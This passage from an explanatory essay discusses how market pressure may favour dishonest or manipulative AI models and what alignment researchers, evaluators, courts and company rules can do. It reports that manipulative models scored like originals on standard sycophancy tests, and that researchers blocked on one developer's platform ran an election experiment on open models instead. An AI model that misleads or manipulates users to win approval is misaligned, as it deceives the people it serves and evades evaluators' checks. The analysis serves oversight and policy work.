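None of the experiments here tests selection among firms. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether companies with more honest models lose customers or funding because of the models' honesty rather than differences in price or ability.

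### What each field can do about it

Alignment researchers can change the training signal by penalising misconduct, waiting for delayed outcomes such as returns and complaints, and not using the same ratings both to train a model and to judge it. Because developers keep updating their models, this work has to continue for as long as users' approval feeds back into training. But it can't stop customers from leaving for a rival that doesn't do the same work.

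Evaluators can measure drift after release, but they need a lot of data. They would need about 36,000 messages from each version of a model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misleading claims from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, by the usual statistical standard. That is a large sample for a test before release but a very small one for a popular chatbot in use. Average scores can also miss drift. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often gave the manipulative models about the same scores as the original. They recommended checking answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do. Outside evaluators would therefore need access to training data and to records of how the model treats vulnerable users.

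Governments and courts can change which traits the market favors. In terms of the Price equation, a fine or a damages award weakens the link between growth and the harmful trait, and a minimum standard for every seller reduces the variation on which selection acts. US consumer protection law already forbids deceptive sales practices, whether a person or a model writes the pitch.

Company rules can also help, but they have gaps. OpenAI's systems blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material but allowed them to train it for sales and social media engagement. The researchers could still run the election experiment on open models, which anyone can download and retrain without the developer's permission. Rules for open models would have to bind the businesses and campaigns that use them.
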